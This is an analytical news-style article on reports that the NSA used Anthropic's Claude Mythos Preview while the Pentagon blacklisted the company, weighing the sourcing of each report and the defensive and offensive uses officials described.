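# The NSA's use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company

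## The NSA, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Mythos Preview

On 19 April 2026, the news site Axios reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, was using Claude Mythos Preview. This artificial intelligence model, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" the month before and was removing the company from its systems. Axios relied on two unnamed sources. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

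### The NSA and its chain of command

The NSA has two jobs, signals intelligence and what it now calls cybersecurity. For the first, it spies on foreign communications and other electronic signals and passes what it learns to policymakers and military commanders. For the second, it protects national security systems, the government computer systems that support intelligence work, military command and weapons. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software can serve either job, since the agency can get it fixed or use it to enter a foreign network.

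The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and its staff deploy to war zones to support troops, according to the agency's *Mission & Combat Support* page. Under a standing order, the Department of Defense's *National Security Agency/Central Security Service (NSA/CSS)* (2010), the Secretary of Defense has "authority, direction, and control" over the NSA and exercises it through the under secretary for intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies as a group, sets the NSA's intelligence priorities, determines the share of its budget that belongs to the national intelligence programme, and holds certain powers over its acquisitions, security and information technology. Both officials therefore have some say in what technology the agency uses, but the Secretary of Defense, in 2026 Pete Hegseth, commands it.

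The same order makes the NSA's director responsible for the security of national security systems across the government. The agency has to assess how secure they are and circulate information about their vulnerabilities. These are the systems that Hegseth said he was protecting when he excluded Anthropic.

The NSA's director also leads Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations on computer networks, including attacks. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, ordered its creation in 2009, and the NSA supplied people and equipment to help start it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Officials call the shared post the "dual hat". The Trump administration considered splitting it but quietly dropped the idea, three people familiar with the matter told The Record for *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. The arrangement was still in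 place in August 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) was published. The Senate confirmed Army Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd to both posts on 10 March 2026 by 71 votes to 29, DefenseScoop reported in *Cyber Command, engaged in war with Iran, gets new commander* (2026). Rudd took charge one week after the formal designation of Anthropic, during a war that Cyber Command was supporting. Because the NSA shares a leader with the organisation that conducts cyberattacks, knowing only that the NSA has a tool does not establish what the tool is for.

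### Anthropic's government work before the break

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling of 27 August in Anthropic's lawsuit, includes that date in its account of undisputed facts. (The court calls the Defense Department the "Department of War", its secondary name since September 2025.) From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One partner, the software company Palantir, had built Claude into its work on classified networks. When Anthropic publicly announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said that the models refused less often when given classified material and were better at interpreting cybersecurity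 data for intelligence analysis.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes. The department had also granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Axios reported in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) that by February 2026 Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems.

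All of this work came under a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do with the model. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, so the dispute was never about hacking foreign networks. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic could neither enforce these prohibitions technically nor see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

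### The contract dispute

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring AI models to the department's three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

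SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarises a podcast in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks for the Pentagon, gave his version of them. One of the scenarios he put to the company gave the United States 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a human operator to pick out the target. Anthropic offered an exception for that scenario and another for drone swarms. Michael did not want exceptions, because he thought nobody could predict every use the military might have for AI over the next twenty years. He also questioned whether the company was dependable, saying "I need someone who's not going to wig out in the middle."

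On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy in the AI strategy memorandum of the Department of War (2026), which went to the directors of all defence agencies, including the NSA's. He ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the department could not work with models "months or years old". Agency heads therefore had instructions to avoid restricted models and to obtain the best ones, and in January nobody had much reason to think that these would conflict.

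Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were too unreliable to power them and the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve them. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind technology, because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable AI could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Amodei supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which make up most of the NSA's mission.

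Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic CEO says AI company 'cannot in good conscience accede'* (2026). The department would not, however, accept a company dictating the terms of operational decisions. Taken at face value, Parnell's assurance means that the two bans would not have stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do, and the dispute was about who decides. But in his podcast remarks, Michael complained that Anthropic would not let the department "bulk-collect public information on people", which is close to the legal practice that worried Amodei, and in his missile scenario he did want a machine to fire by itself. So there were real uses that the law allowed and Anthropic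 forbade, even if no one had yet tried them with Claude.

Before Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, a defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Hegseth brought his deputy, two under secretaries, his spokesman and the department's top lawyer to the meeting. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until late afternoon on Friday 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president compel companies to serve national defence. Hegseth also raised a claim, which Amodei denied, that Anthropic had questioned Palantir about Claude's part in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

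Amodei refused two days later, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He said Anthropic would help with the handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. That evening, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing,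 said it was dropping Anthropic from its main contract schedule, as the law firm Venable noted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*.

The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets it exclude a supplier from national security systems to guard against sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In a supporting memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, which Anthropic says it has no means of doing. Hegseth made a parallel determination under another statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, also on 3 March, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*.

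Even then the two sides kept talking. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court. He also offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost for as long as the transition took and the government allowed.

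### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the general-purpose model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long and wanted defenders to have a head start.

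Anthropic gave them one through Project Glasswing. It named twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. They were to use the model for defensive security work, such as searching their own code for flaws or trying to break into their own systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name but described as builders or maintainers of critical software infrastructure. They could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. They could reach it through Anthropic's own service or the commercial clouds of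 Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Partners would share lessons with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Accounts differ on how many organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Axios reported on 19 April that around 40 did and that Anthropic had announced 12 of them, which would leave about 28 unnamed. Anthropic's announcement counted the 40-odd organisations in addition to the 12, as did Fortune (2026) on launch day. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from June, refers to "roughly 50 initial partners", which fits the larger count. The difference matters a little here because one of Axios's sources said the NSA was among the unnamed organisations.

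No government agency appeared on the public list. Anthropic said only that it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. According to the August court ruling, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company had the model, and later gave access to "government partners", whom the ruling does not name in that passage. Anthropic did not publish terms for such partners. Glasswing's announced defensive purpose is therefore a poor guide to what an intelligence agency could do with the model, especially since the Pentagon's older usage policy for Claude had allowed offensive cyber operations.

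### Timeline to 19 April 2026

- **24 February:** Hegseth gives Amodei until Friday to accept "all lawful uses".
- **26 February:** Amodei refuses.
- **27 February:** Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the supply chain designation.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signs the formal designations. Anthropic receives its letter the next day.
- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer gives the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.
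- **10 March:** The Senate confirms Rudd as head of the NSA and Cyber Command.
- **26 March:** A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks the February directives and the section 3252 designation, and delays the effect of her ruling by seven days. Under Lin's order (2026) the Pentagon remains free to choose other suppliers.
- **2 April:** The government appeals, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.
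- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- **8 April:** The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the section 4713 designation while it hears Anthropic's challenge.
- **17 April:** Amodei discusses Mythos with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.
- **19 April:** Axios reports that the NSA is using Mythos Preview.

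## What the Axios report of April 2026 established

Maria Curi and Sam Sabin wrote the 19 April report for Axios. It was only a few hundred words long, and some of its claims were better supported than others.

| What Axios reported | What it rested on |
|---|---|
| The NSA was using Mythos Preview | Two unnamed sources |
| The model was also in wider use within the Defense Department | One unnamed source |
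| The NSA was among the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named | One unnamed source |
| The military was "broadening its use of Anthropic's tools" | Axios's own wording, with no source attached |
| The NSA's British counterparts had access through the UK's AI Security Institute | The counterparts' own statements |
| How the NSA was using the model | Axios called this "unclear" |

Axios identified its informants only as "two sources", without the description reporters usually give to hint at how a source would know something, such as "a defence official" or "a person briefed on the talks". Readers cannot tell whether the two worked for the government, Anthropic or someone else, or whether they had seen the model in use or only heard about it. Judging by the wording, the person who described wider use was probably one of the two, in which case the other either did not know about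 it or did not mention it. Axios also did not say whether the same person supplied the detail about the unnamed organisations.

That detail suggests how the NSA got the model. If the agency was one of the 40 or so organisations on Anthropic's list, it may have got access through Project Glasswing, alongside banks and software companies, and may have accepted the programme's defensive purpose. But Axios did not name Glasswing or describe any terms, and Anthropic could have made a separate arrangement with the NSA and still counted it among its users.

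The sentence about the military "broadening" its use went further than the sourcing. Axios's source said that people elsewhere in the department also had Mythos Preview, but Axios turned this claim about one model at one moment into a trend covering all of Anthropic's products. The department had been under orders since February to phase out those products. Ten days after the scoop, Axios reported in *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* that the Pentagon was still using Claude on old terms of service and was not receiving the latest updates. Some offices could have been taking up Mythos Preview while others were giving up Claude, so one person's remark about wider use doesn't show whether total use was rising or falling.

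### Official responses

Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment to Axios. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond.

Reuters repeated the claim the same Sunday in *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), and newspapers and radio stations around the country ran the story under the Reuters name. Reuters wrote that it "could not immediately verify the report" and that Anthropic, the NSA and the Defense Department had not immediately responded outside business hours. This does not conflict with Axios's account of who declined to comment, since the two newsrooms made separate enquiries. Because Reuters had not found a source of its own, its story does not independently confirm Axios's report, but it does not count against it either.

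Nobody denied the report, which is weak evidence that it was true. The Pentagon had a good reason to deny it if it was false, because it was defending in court its finding that Anthropic's products endangered national security systems, and a report that its own spy agency used one of them was embarrassing. But spy agencies seldom discuss their tools, and government lawyers tend to discourage comment on anything related to an ongoing case, so the Pentagon would probably have declined to comment whether the report was true or not.

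### How retellings changed the report

Within two days, several outlets had repeated the story with small changes, most of which made it sound firmer. Reuters attributed the claim about wider use in the department to "sources", though Axios had cited only one. Engadget's *The NSA is reportedly using Anthropic's new model Mythos* described Axios's two sources as having "knowledge of the matter", a description Axios had not used.

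The trade site eWeek changed more of Axios's account. On 21 April, Curry (2026) wrote in *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic's Mythos AI Despite 'Supply Chain Risk' Designation* that the NSA was using the model "to scan its own environments for potential security vulnerabilities". Axios had said this about other organisations with access, directly after saying that the NSA's own use was unclear. Curry also attributed the claim that the NSA was among the 40 organisations to "sources", in the plural.

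It was a reasonable guess, because the NSA is responsible for the security of sensitive government networks and most other users were scanning their own systems. Later reporting gave it some independent support but also showed that it was incomplete. By 1 May, Curry (2026) had relayed a report, in *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, that the agency had been looking for flaws in Microsoft's software. In August, officials told The New York Times about both defensive tests and an interest in foreign networks. Readers who relied on eWeek in April would have thought the NSA's use was purely defensive, although nobody had yet reported that.

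Axios also did not say where the model ran, so its report does not establish that Mythos Preview was on the NSA's classified networks. Putting a model on such a network is a much bigger step than giving a few analysts a login, because the network is closed to the outside and someone has to install the model inside it. Axios's wording could describe any of the three kinds of "access" that Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) describes: using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government environment, or having it to test the security of classified networks.

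The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* stayed close to the original report, attributing the NSA's use to the two sources without guessing at its purpose. Axios itself listed the NSA among the organisations using Mythos on 21 April, and again on 29 April, without mentioning any sources. Its reporters evidently stood by the story and may have learned more in the meantime, but they cited nothing new.

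### What two unnamed sources can show

Whether an agency uses a piece of software is a simple fact that many people would know, including the analysts who use it, their managers, the staff who set up the accounts, and people at the supplier. If two of them tell a reporter the same thing, that is decent evidence, provided neither is just repeating the other. Axios did not say whether it had checked that its sources were independent in this way.

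Other Axios reporting from the same week helps show how reliable such claims are. On 17 April, in *Anthropic's peace talks*, Axios wrote that parts of the intelligence community were testing Mythos, as was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. Four days later, in *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, Axios cited two sources who said that CISA did not have the model. Axios did not explain the discrepancy. An Anthropic official had told its reporters earlier in the month that the company had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, and someone may have mistaken that briefing for a trial of the model.

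The mistake, if it was one, was in a passing line with no stated source, while the correction had two sources, as many as the claim about the NSA. The episode therefore gives little reason to doubt that the NSA was using the model, but more reason to be careful about the word "using". In April people in Washington were hearing about Mythos, watching demonstrations of it, testing it and putting it to work, and these were easy to confuse. Axios reported on 17 April that intelligence agencies were "testing" the model and on 19 April that the NSA was "using" it. The change may reflect better information or only a different choice of verb.

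The Axios report does not give the scale or start date of the NSA's use of Mythos Preview. It could have been a trial by one small team or regular use by hundreds of people. The NSA probably started using the model in the twelve days after Anthropic announced it on 7 April, but the company had briefed officials earlier and could have let some of them try it before the announcement.

Axios did not report who approved the use. Hegseth may have agreed to an exception, or officials below him may have gone ahead without asking. The White House does not seem to have given agencies general permission. Axios reported on 16 April, in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), that agencies had been asking the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises them for the president, whether they could use Mythos. The office had replied that it was looking into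 this. Two sources thought that agencies might get access "in the coming weeks". If the NSA already had the model by then, it had probably got it some other way.

Axios also did not report the terms of the NSA's access, including whether the agency paid, whether it signed a usage policy, and whether that policy allowed offensive operations. In August, Defense One, citing The New York Times, wrote that the NSA had "gotten carveouts" with the company. This suggests some kind of negotiated exception, but it does not show what the exception covered or whether it existed in April.

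### Possible motives

Anonymous sources usually have a motive for talking to reporters. Axios's coverage that week shows who stood to gain from this story, but not who supplied it.

Anthropic's supporters had an obvious interest in the report. The company was arguing in court that it was not a security risk, and few endorsements could help it more than use by the NSA, which is part of the department that had called it a risk. An administration official complained to Axios on 16 April that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" and said, "They're succeeding." That official disliked the company and also spoke anonymously, so the remark warrants the same skepticism as other anonymous claims.

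Some people in the government also wanted the dispute to end. A source told Axios for its 17 April story on the White House meeting with Amodei, "Everyone's complaining. There's all this drama." A source close to the negotiations told Axios that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to do without the model and "a gift to China". Public knowledge that the NSA already had Mythos helped officials who thought this way, as well as those at the Treasury and elsewhere who were trying to get it for their own departments. By the end of the month, one Axios source described the White House's plans as a way to "save face and bring em back in".

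Someone on the Pentagon's side could also have had a reason to talk. An official who supported the blacklist and discovered that the NSA was using Mythos Preview might have hoped publicity would force the agency to stop.

Three days before Axios reported on the NSA, another administration official told the outlet that "All the intel agencies use Anthropic" and that every agency "except War" wanted to. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Department of War, so both the first claim and the exception apply to it. The official was probably speaking loosely, but the remark shows that at least one person in the administration saw the intelligence agencies as separate from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

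A source with any of these motives could have exaggerated, but inventing the NSA's use of the model would have been risky, because people at the agency and at Anthropic would have known it was false and could have told another reporter. The claim that the model was used "more widely within the department" was easier to exaggerate, because it is too vague for anyone to disprove easily. It also came from one person, which makes it the weakest of the sourced claims in the report.

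### Later confirmation

Other newsrooms soon found sources who said the same about the NSA. In May, Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) noted that people familiar with the matter had confirmed to the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that the agency was among those with access. These sources were also anonymous and may have been the same people who spoke to Axios, but Nextgov/FCW had done its own reporting. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Politico that NSA director Rudd had briefed him and the committee's chairman on Mythos. Warner spoke under his own name, but the briefing does not prove that the NSA used the model.

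The claim about wider use in the department later gained support from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's leading critic of Anthropic and the under secretary who had handled the failed talks with the company. On 12 May Mike Stone of Reuters, citing Michael, reported that the Pentagon was deploying Mythos to find and patch vulnerabilities across the government. Michael's own words, as the trade publication MeriTalk quoted them, apparently from the same event, were more guarded. He said that finding and patching flaws was "the use case for Mythos across the government", that officials were using such models "to figure out what they can do", and that Anthropic was still "not going to be a vendor to the Department of War". Michael was speaking on the record, but he did not name the NSA, and his remarks came three weeks after the Axios report.

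More evidence came in June, when a dispute over export controls cut off some of the NSA's access to Mythos 5, the successor model. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two unnamed people who described the loss. Most of what they said concerns Mythos 5 and so proves nothing about April. But one of them added that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions "under prior arrangements", which implies that it had such arrangements for Mythos Preview.

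The same article best supports the claim that the NSA was one of Anthropic's unnamed organisations. An American official had told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, staff who attack their own side's networks to find weak points, were authorised through Project Glasswing to use Mythos. The official was correcting a remark by Warner about the model and classified systems, and took it for granted that the NSA had been using it. Defense One took this from the editor's post on X, so it is third-hand, but it is more specific than anything in the original scoop.

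By August, current and former officials had told The New York Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. There is little reason to doubt that the agency used the model, since several newsrooms have reported it and no one has denied it. The evidence for use as early as 19 April is thinner, consisting of Axios's two sources and the people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW in the following weeks.

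At a conference in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One, but he still did not say which ones the agency already had.

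## What officials, a senator and later reports say the NSA does with Mythos

Axios first reported the NSA's use of Mythos Preview in April but could not say what the agency wanted it for. Between May and September, unnamed officials, people close to Anthropic and one senator gave partial accounts. Most described defensive work, meaning searching for flaws in American systems and software so they can be fixed. Two newspapers also reported work aimed at foreign networks.

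### Tests on Microsoft software

Bloomberg was the first to report a specific task the NSA was using Mythos for. Officials told its reporters that the agency was using the model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft software and comparing it with the agency's other tools, according to Curry's 1 May summary of the story. The model's speed and efficiency had reportedly impressed the agency. This was Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 did not come out until June.

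The officials did not say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about them. If it did, it was testing the model on known flaws. Otherwise, it had learned of new flaws in software that governments use worldwide, and had to decide whether to tell Microsoft. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner and was probably running the model on its own code, so the NSA could not have counted on keeping such a flaw to itself for long.

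Curry added that it was unclear whether the NSA or any other part of the administration had used Mythos offensively. Emil Michael's remark on 12 May about finding and patching flaws also suggested defensive use, but he was talking about the government as a whole.

### The Financial Times report on offensive operations

On 4 June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency. *US spy agency using Anthropic AI tech for cyberwar* (Glenton, 2026) quotes the report's central passages. Other outlets soon repeated the story, including Tom's Hardware the next day in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026). These articles all rely on the Financial Times and add no further evidence.

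The Financial Times called the staff "forward-deployed engineers", the software industry's term for a supplier's employees who work at a customer's site and adapt the product to the customer's needs. The newspaper said they were there to guide the NSA's use of the technology and "customise models for specific applications", citing "two people familiar with the arrangement".

The newspaper had less evidence about the operations, and said it was unclear whether the engineers were helping with active ones. One person "close to the situation" said that Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but that does not mean the NSA had used it there. Two headlines nevertheless presented both countries as targets. Glenton's said the NSA was using Anthropic's technology "for cyberwar against China and Iran", and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly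 powering NSA offensive cyber ops* also names them in its full title.

"Offensive cyber operations" can mean breaking into a network to spy on it, which is part of the NSA's signals intelligence work, or disrupting and damaging the network, which is Cyber Command's job. People also use the term loosely for preparatory work, such as finding flaws in foreign systems and writing exploits (working code that uses a flaw) for later use. Half a dozen engineers adapting a model would fit the preparatory work best. A comment Glenton quotes from a source close to Anthropic would fit it too. The source argued that strong defence depends on learning to attack well, and that if nobody used Mythos to build "attack agents", adversaries would find a way to do it. Because someone on the company's side of the dispute was defending offensive work to a reporter, it is more likely that some was going on.

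The Financial Times published its report five days before Anthropic launched Mythos 5, so it was probably describing Mythos Preview, though the engineers could have been preparing the NSA for the newer model. If they were customising models, the agency's version may have behaved differently from the one that outside organisations tested.

### Warner's remark about classified systems

A week later, on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it had taken hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to the NSA's director, Rudd. Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he was speaking at another committee's public hearing on AI policy. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists witnesses from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now.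 None of them represented the NSA or Anthropic, so no witness could be expected to confirm or correct what Warner said.

Warner brought up the episode to argue that the government should not leave the testing of powerful AI models to the goodwill of their makers. Virtual Uncle's newsletter *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* has a longer version of the quotation, in which he praises the company, saying "thank God it was Anthropic", and warns against relying on "a less ethical CEO".

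As vice-chair, Warner gets classified briefings, including Rudd's on Mythos, so he was in a much better position to know than most of the people reporters had quoted. But he was repeating one sentence from a private conversation, from memory or notes, while making an argument that would benefit from a dramatic example. Rudd may have added qualifications that Warner left out. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, from mid-June, carefully attributed the remark to Warner's account of what Rudd had told him.

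Social media users were less careful. The newsletter Virtual Uncle describes a widely shared post that began "BREAKING: NSA confirms", although the agency had confirmed nothing. Other posts used the phrase "classified test systems", which Warner had not used. The newsletter's own explanation is that the NSA ran Mythos against replicas of its classified networks. That would be a sensible way to run such a test, but the newsletter gives no source.

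### The official's account to the Associated Press

On 23 June an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which appears in full in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic had worked with American intelligence agencies, through Project Glasswing, to test highly sensitive government computer systems with Mythos. According to the official, the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

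In both accounts, Mythos worked on secret government systems and got results in hours, but the accounts differ on what those results were. The official credited Mythos with finding flaws. Warner's phrase "broke into" implies that it also wrote exploits for them, got the exploits past whatever defences were running, and reached something worth having.

The accounts also differ in scope. The official mentioned "certain vulnerabilities" and gave no number of systems, while Warner said "almost all". The government has so many classified systems that testing nearly all of them within weeks of getting a new tool seems implausible. Rudd may have meant almost all the systems in the exercise, which could have been a handful.

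Neither account says what the testers gave the model to start with. The testers probably began with some access to these closed networks, and they may have had source code or passwords. Finding flaws under those conditions is useful to defenders, but it does not show that a foreign hacker with the same model could get in from outside.

The official and Warner, who was relaying Rudd's briefing, may both have described the same events accurately. Mythos could have found the flaws within hours, and the testers could have used them to get into the systems later, with or without the model's help. The official's statement is consistent with this because it covers only the first hours. In that case, Warner, or Rudd before him, may have described the two stages as one. The official may also have played down the results, because the government had a reason to want a calmer account in print after twelve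 days of headlines about an AI model breaking into the country's secrets.

On present evidence, the official's version is safer to rely on because it is more specific about the test and claims less. It also fits another official's statement, reported by Defense One, that NSA red teams could use Mythos through Glasswing. That statement helps fill a gap in the Associated Press story, where the official mentions "intelligence agencies" without saying that the NSA ran the tests. The exercise would have been ordinary work for the NSA, though Mythos was an unusual tool.

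Warner and the official both said only "Mythos", and later reports differ on which model the testers used. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* names Mythos Preview, while Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* names Mythos 5. Chomsky also describes the systems as the NSA's own, whereas Warner said "our classified systems".

The test much more likely involved Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic distributed through Glasswing from April. Mythos 5 came out only two days before Warner spoke. Unless Anthropic had supplied it before release, the agencies would have had to run the test, and Rudd and Warner would have had to learn the results, within those two days. Early access is possible, but neither Warner nor the official mentioned any. Chomsky may have assumed that the test involved Mythos 5 because the government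 restricted that model on 12 June, the day after the hearing.

### The New York Times report on foreign networks

On 16 August, The New York Times published the most detailed account of the NSA's interest in foreign networks. Antipov (2026) summarised it two days later for the Russian site SecurityLab in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* ("The US military thought it had got rid of Anthropic"). According to the newspaper's sources, the NSA had permission to use several versions of Mythos experimentally, and was checking the security of American military networks and looking for potential weak points in the infrastructure of adversaries, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

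SecurityLab goes further in its headline, saying that the NSA is secretly testing Mythos "on the networks" of those four countries, but the article does not establish that. An agency can look for weak points in a foreign country's infrastructure without touching it, by studying copies of the software and equipment the country is known to use. It can also scan the systems from outside or break into them. Antipov's summary could describe any of these methods, each of which carries more risk of discovery and retaliation than the one before.

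The sources were unnamed current and former officials. One former senior official said that giving up Mythos entirely would amount to "unilateral disarmament". This person clearly wanted the government to keep the model, and so might have overstated its uses. But the officials had less obvious reason to exaggerate than people close to Anthropic, and they described the use as experimental, which is a modest claim.

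By then Mythos was becoming an exception within the military. Officials told the newspaper that other companies' models had almost completely replaced Claude Gov, and that Maven, a system that helps analyse intelligence and choose targets for air strikes, no longer used Anthropic's tools. If so, the NSA was keeping Mythos for what it could do with software flaws while the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's models in other work.

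The two newspapers' reports support each other on the main point, that the NSA's interest in Mythos extended to other countries' networks. They appeared ten weeks apart and drew on at least some different kinds of sources, though a few people may have spoken to both papers. They differ on how far the work had gone. The Financial Times wrote in June of deploying Mythos for offensive operations, while the August report described experiments and a search for potential weaknesses. The June story may have used "operations" to mean preparation, or the two sets of sources may have known about different teams. The August report covered "versions" of Mythos together, so it does not show which version the NSA tried on which task. By then the agency had also had access to Mythos 5, though parts of the agency lost it in June.

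### Model testing and data analysis

On 27 August Defense One reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary programme for testing AI models. Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, did not say which companies were taking part. In June President Trump had ordered a voluntary system that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release.

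This gives the NSA another reason to have a model. An agency assessing how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands has to run it, and may well ask it to find flaws and write exploits without planning to use the results. Some of the "testing" of Mythos that officials described in the spring could have been partly for this purpose. By comparing Mythos with other tools on Microsoft software, the NSA would have learned both whether the model was worth adopting and what a hostile government could do with a similar one.

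In September the agency's cybersecurity chief said they expected AI to do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Helping analysts search intercepted communications and other records is closer to surveillance than any use of Mythos that officials had described. As a general-purpose model, Mythos could presumably do this work, but so could many others. The official was talking about AI in general, so the remarks are not evidence that NSA analysts use Mythos for it.

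### Which terms apply to the NSA

No source shows which terms govern the NSA's use of Mythos. The best-documented terms that might apply are in the Pentagon's usage policy for Claude. According to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans. If it also covers Mythos, the NSA could use the model to break into a Chinese network but not to assemble files on millions of Americans from commercial data, even where the government can legally buy the data.

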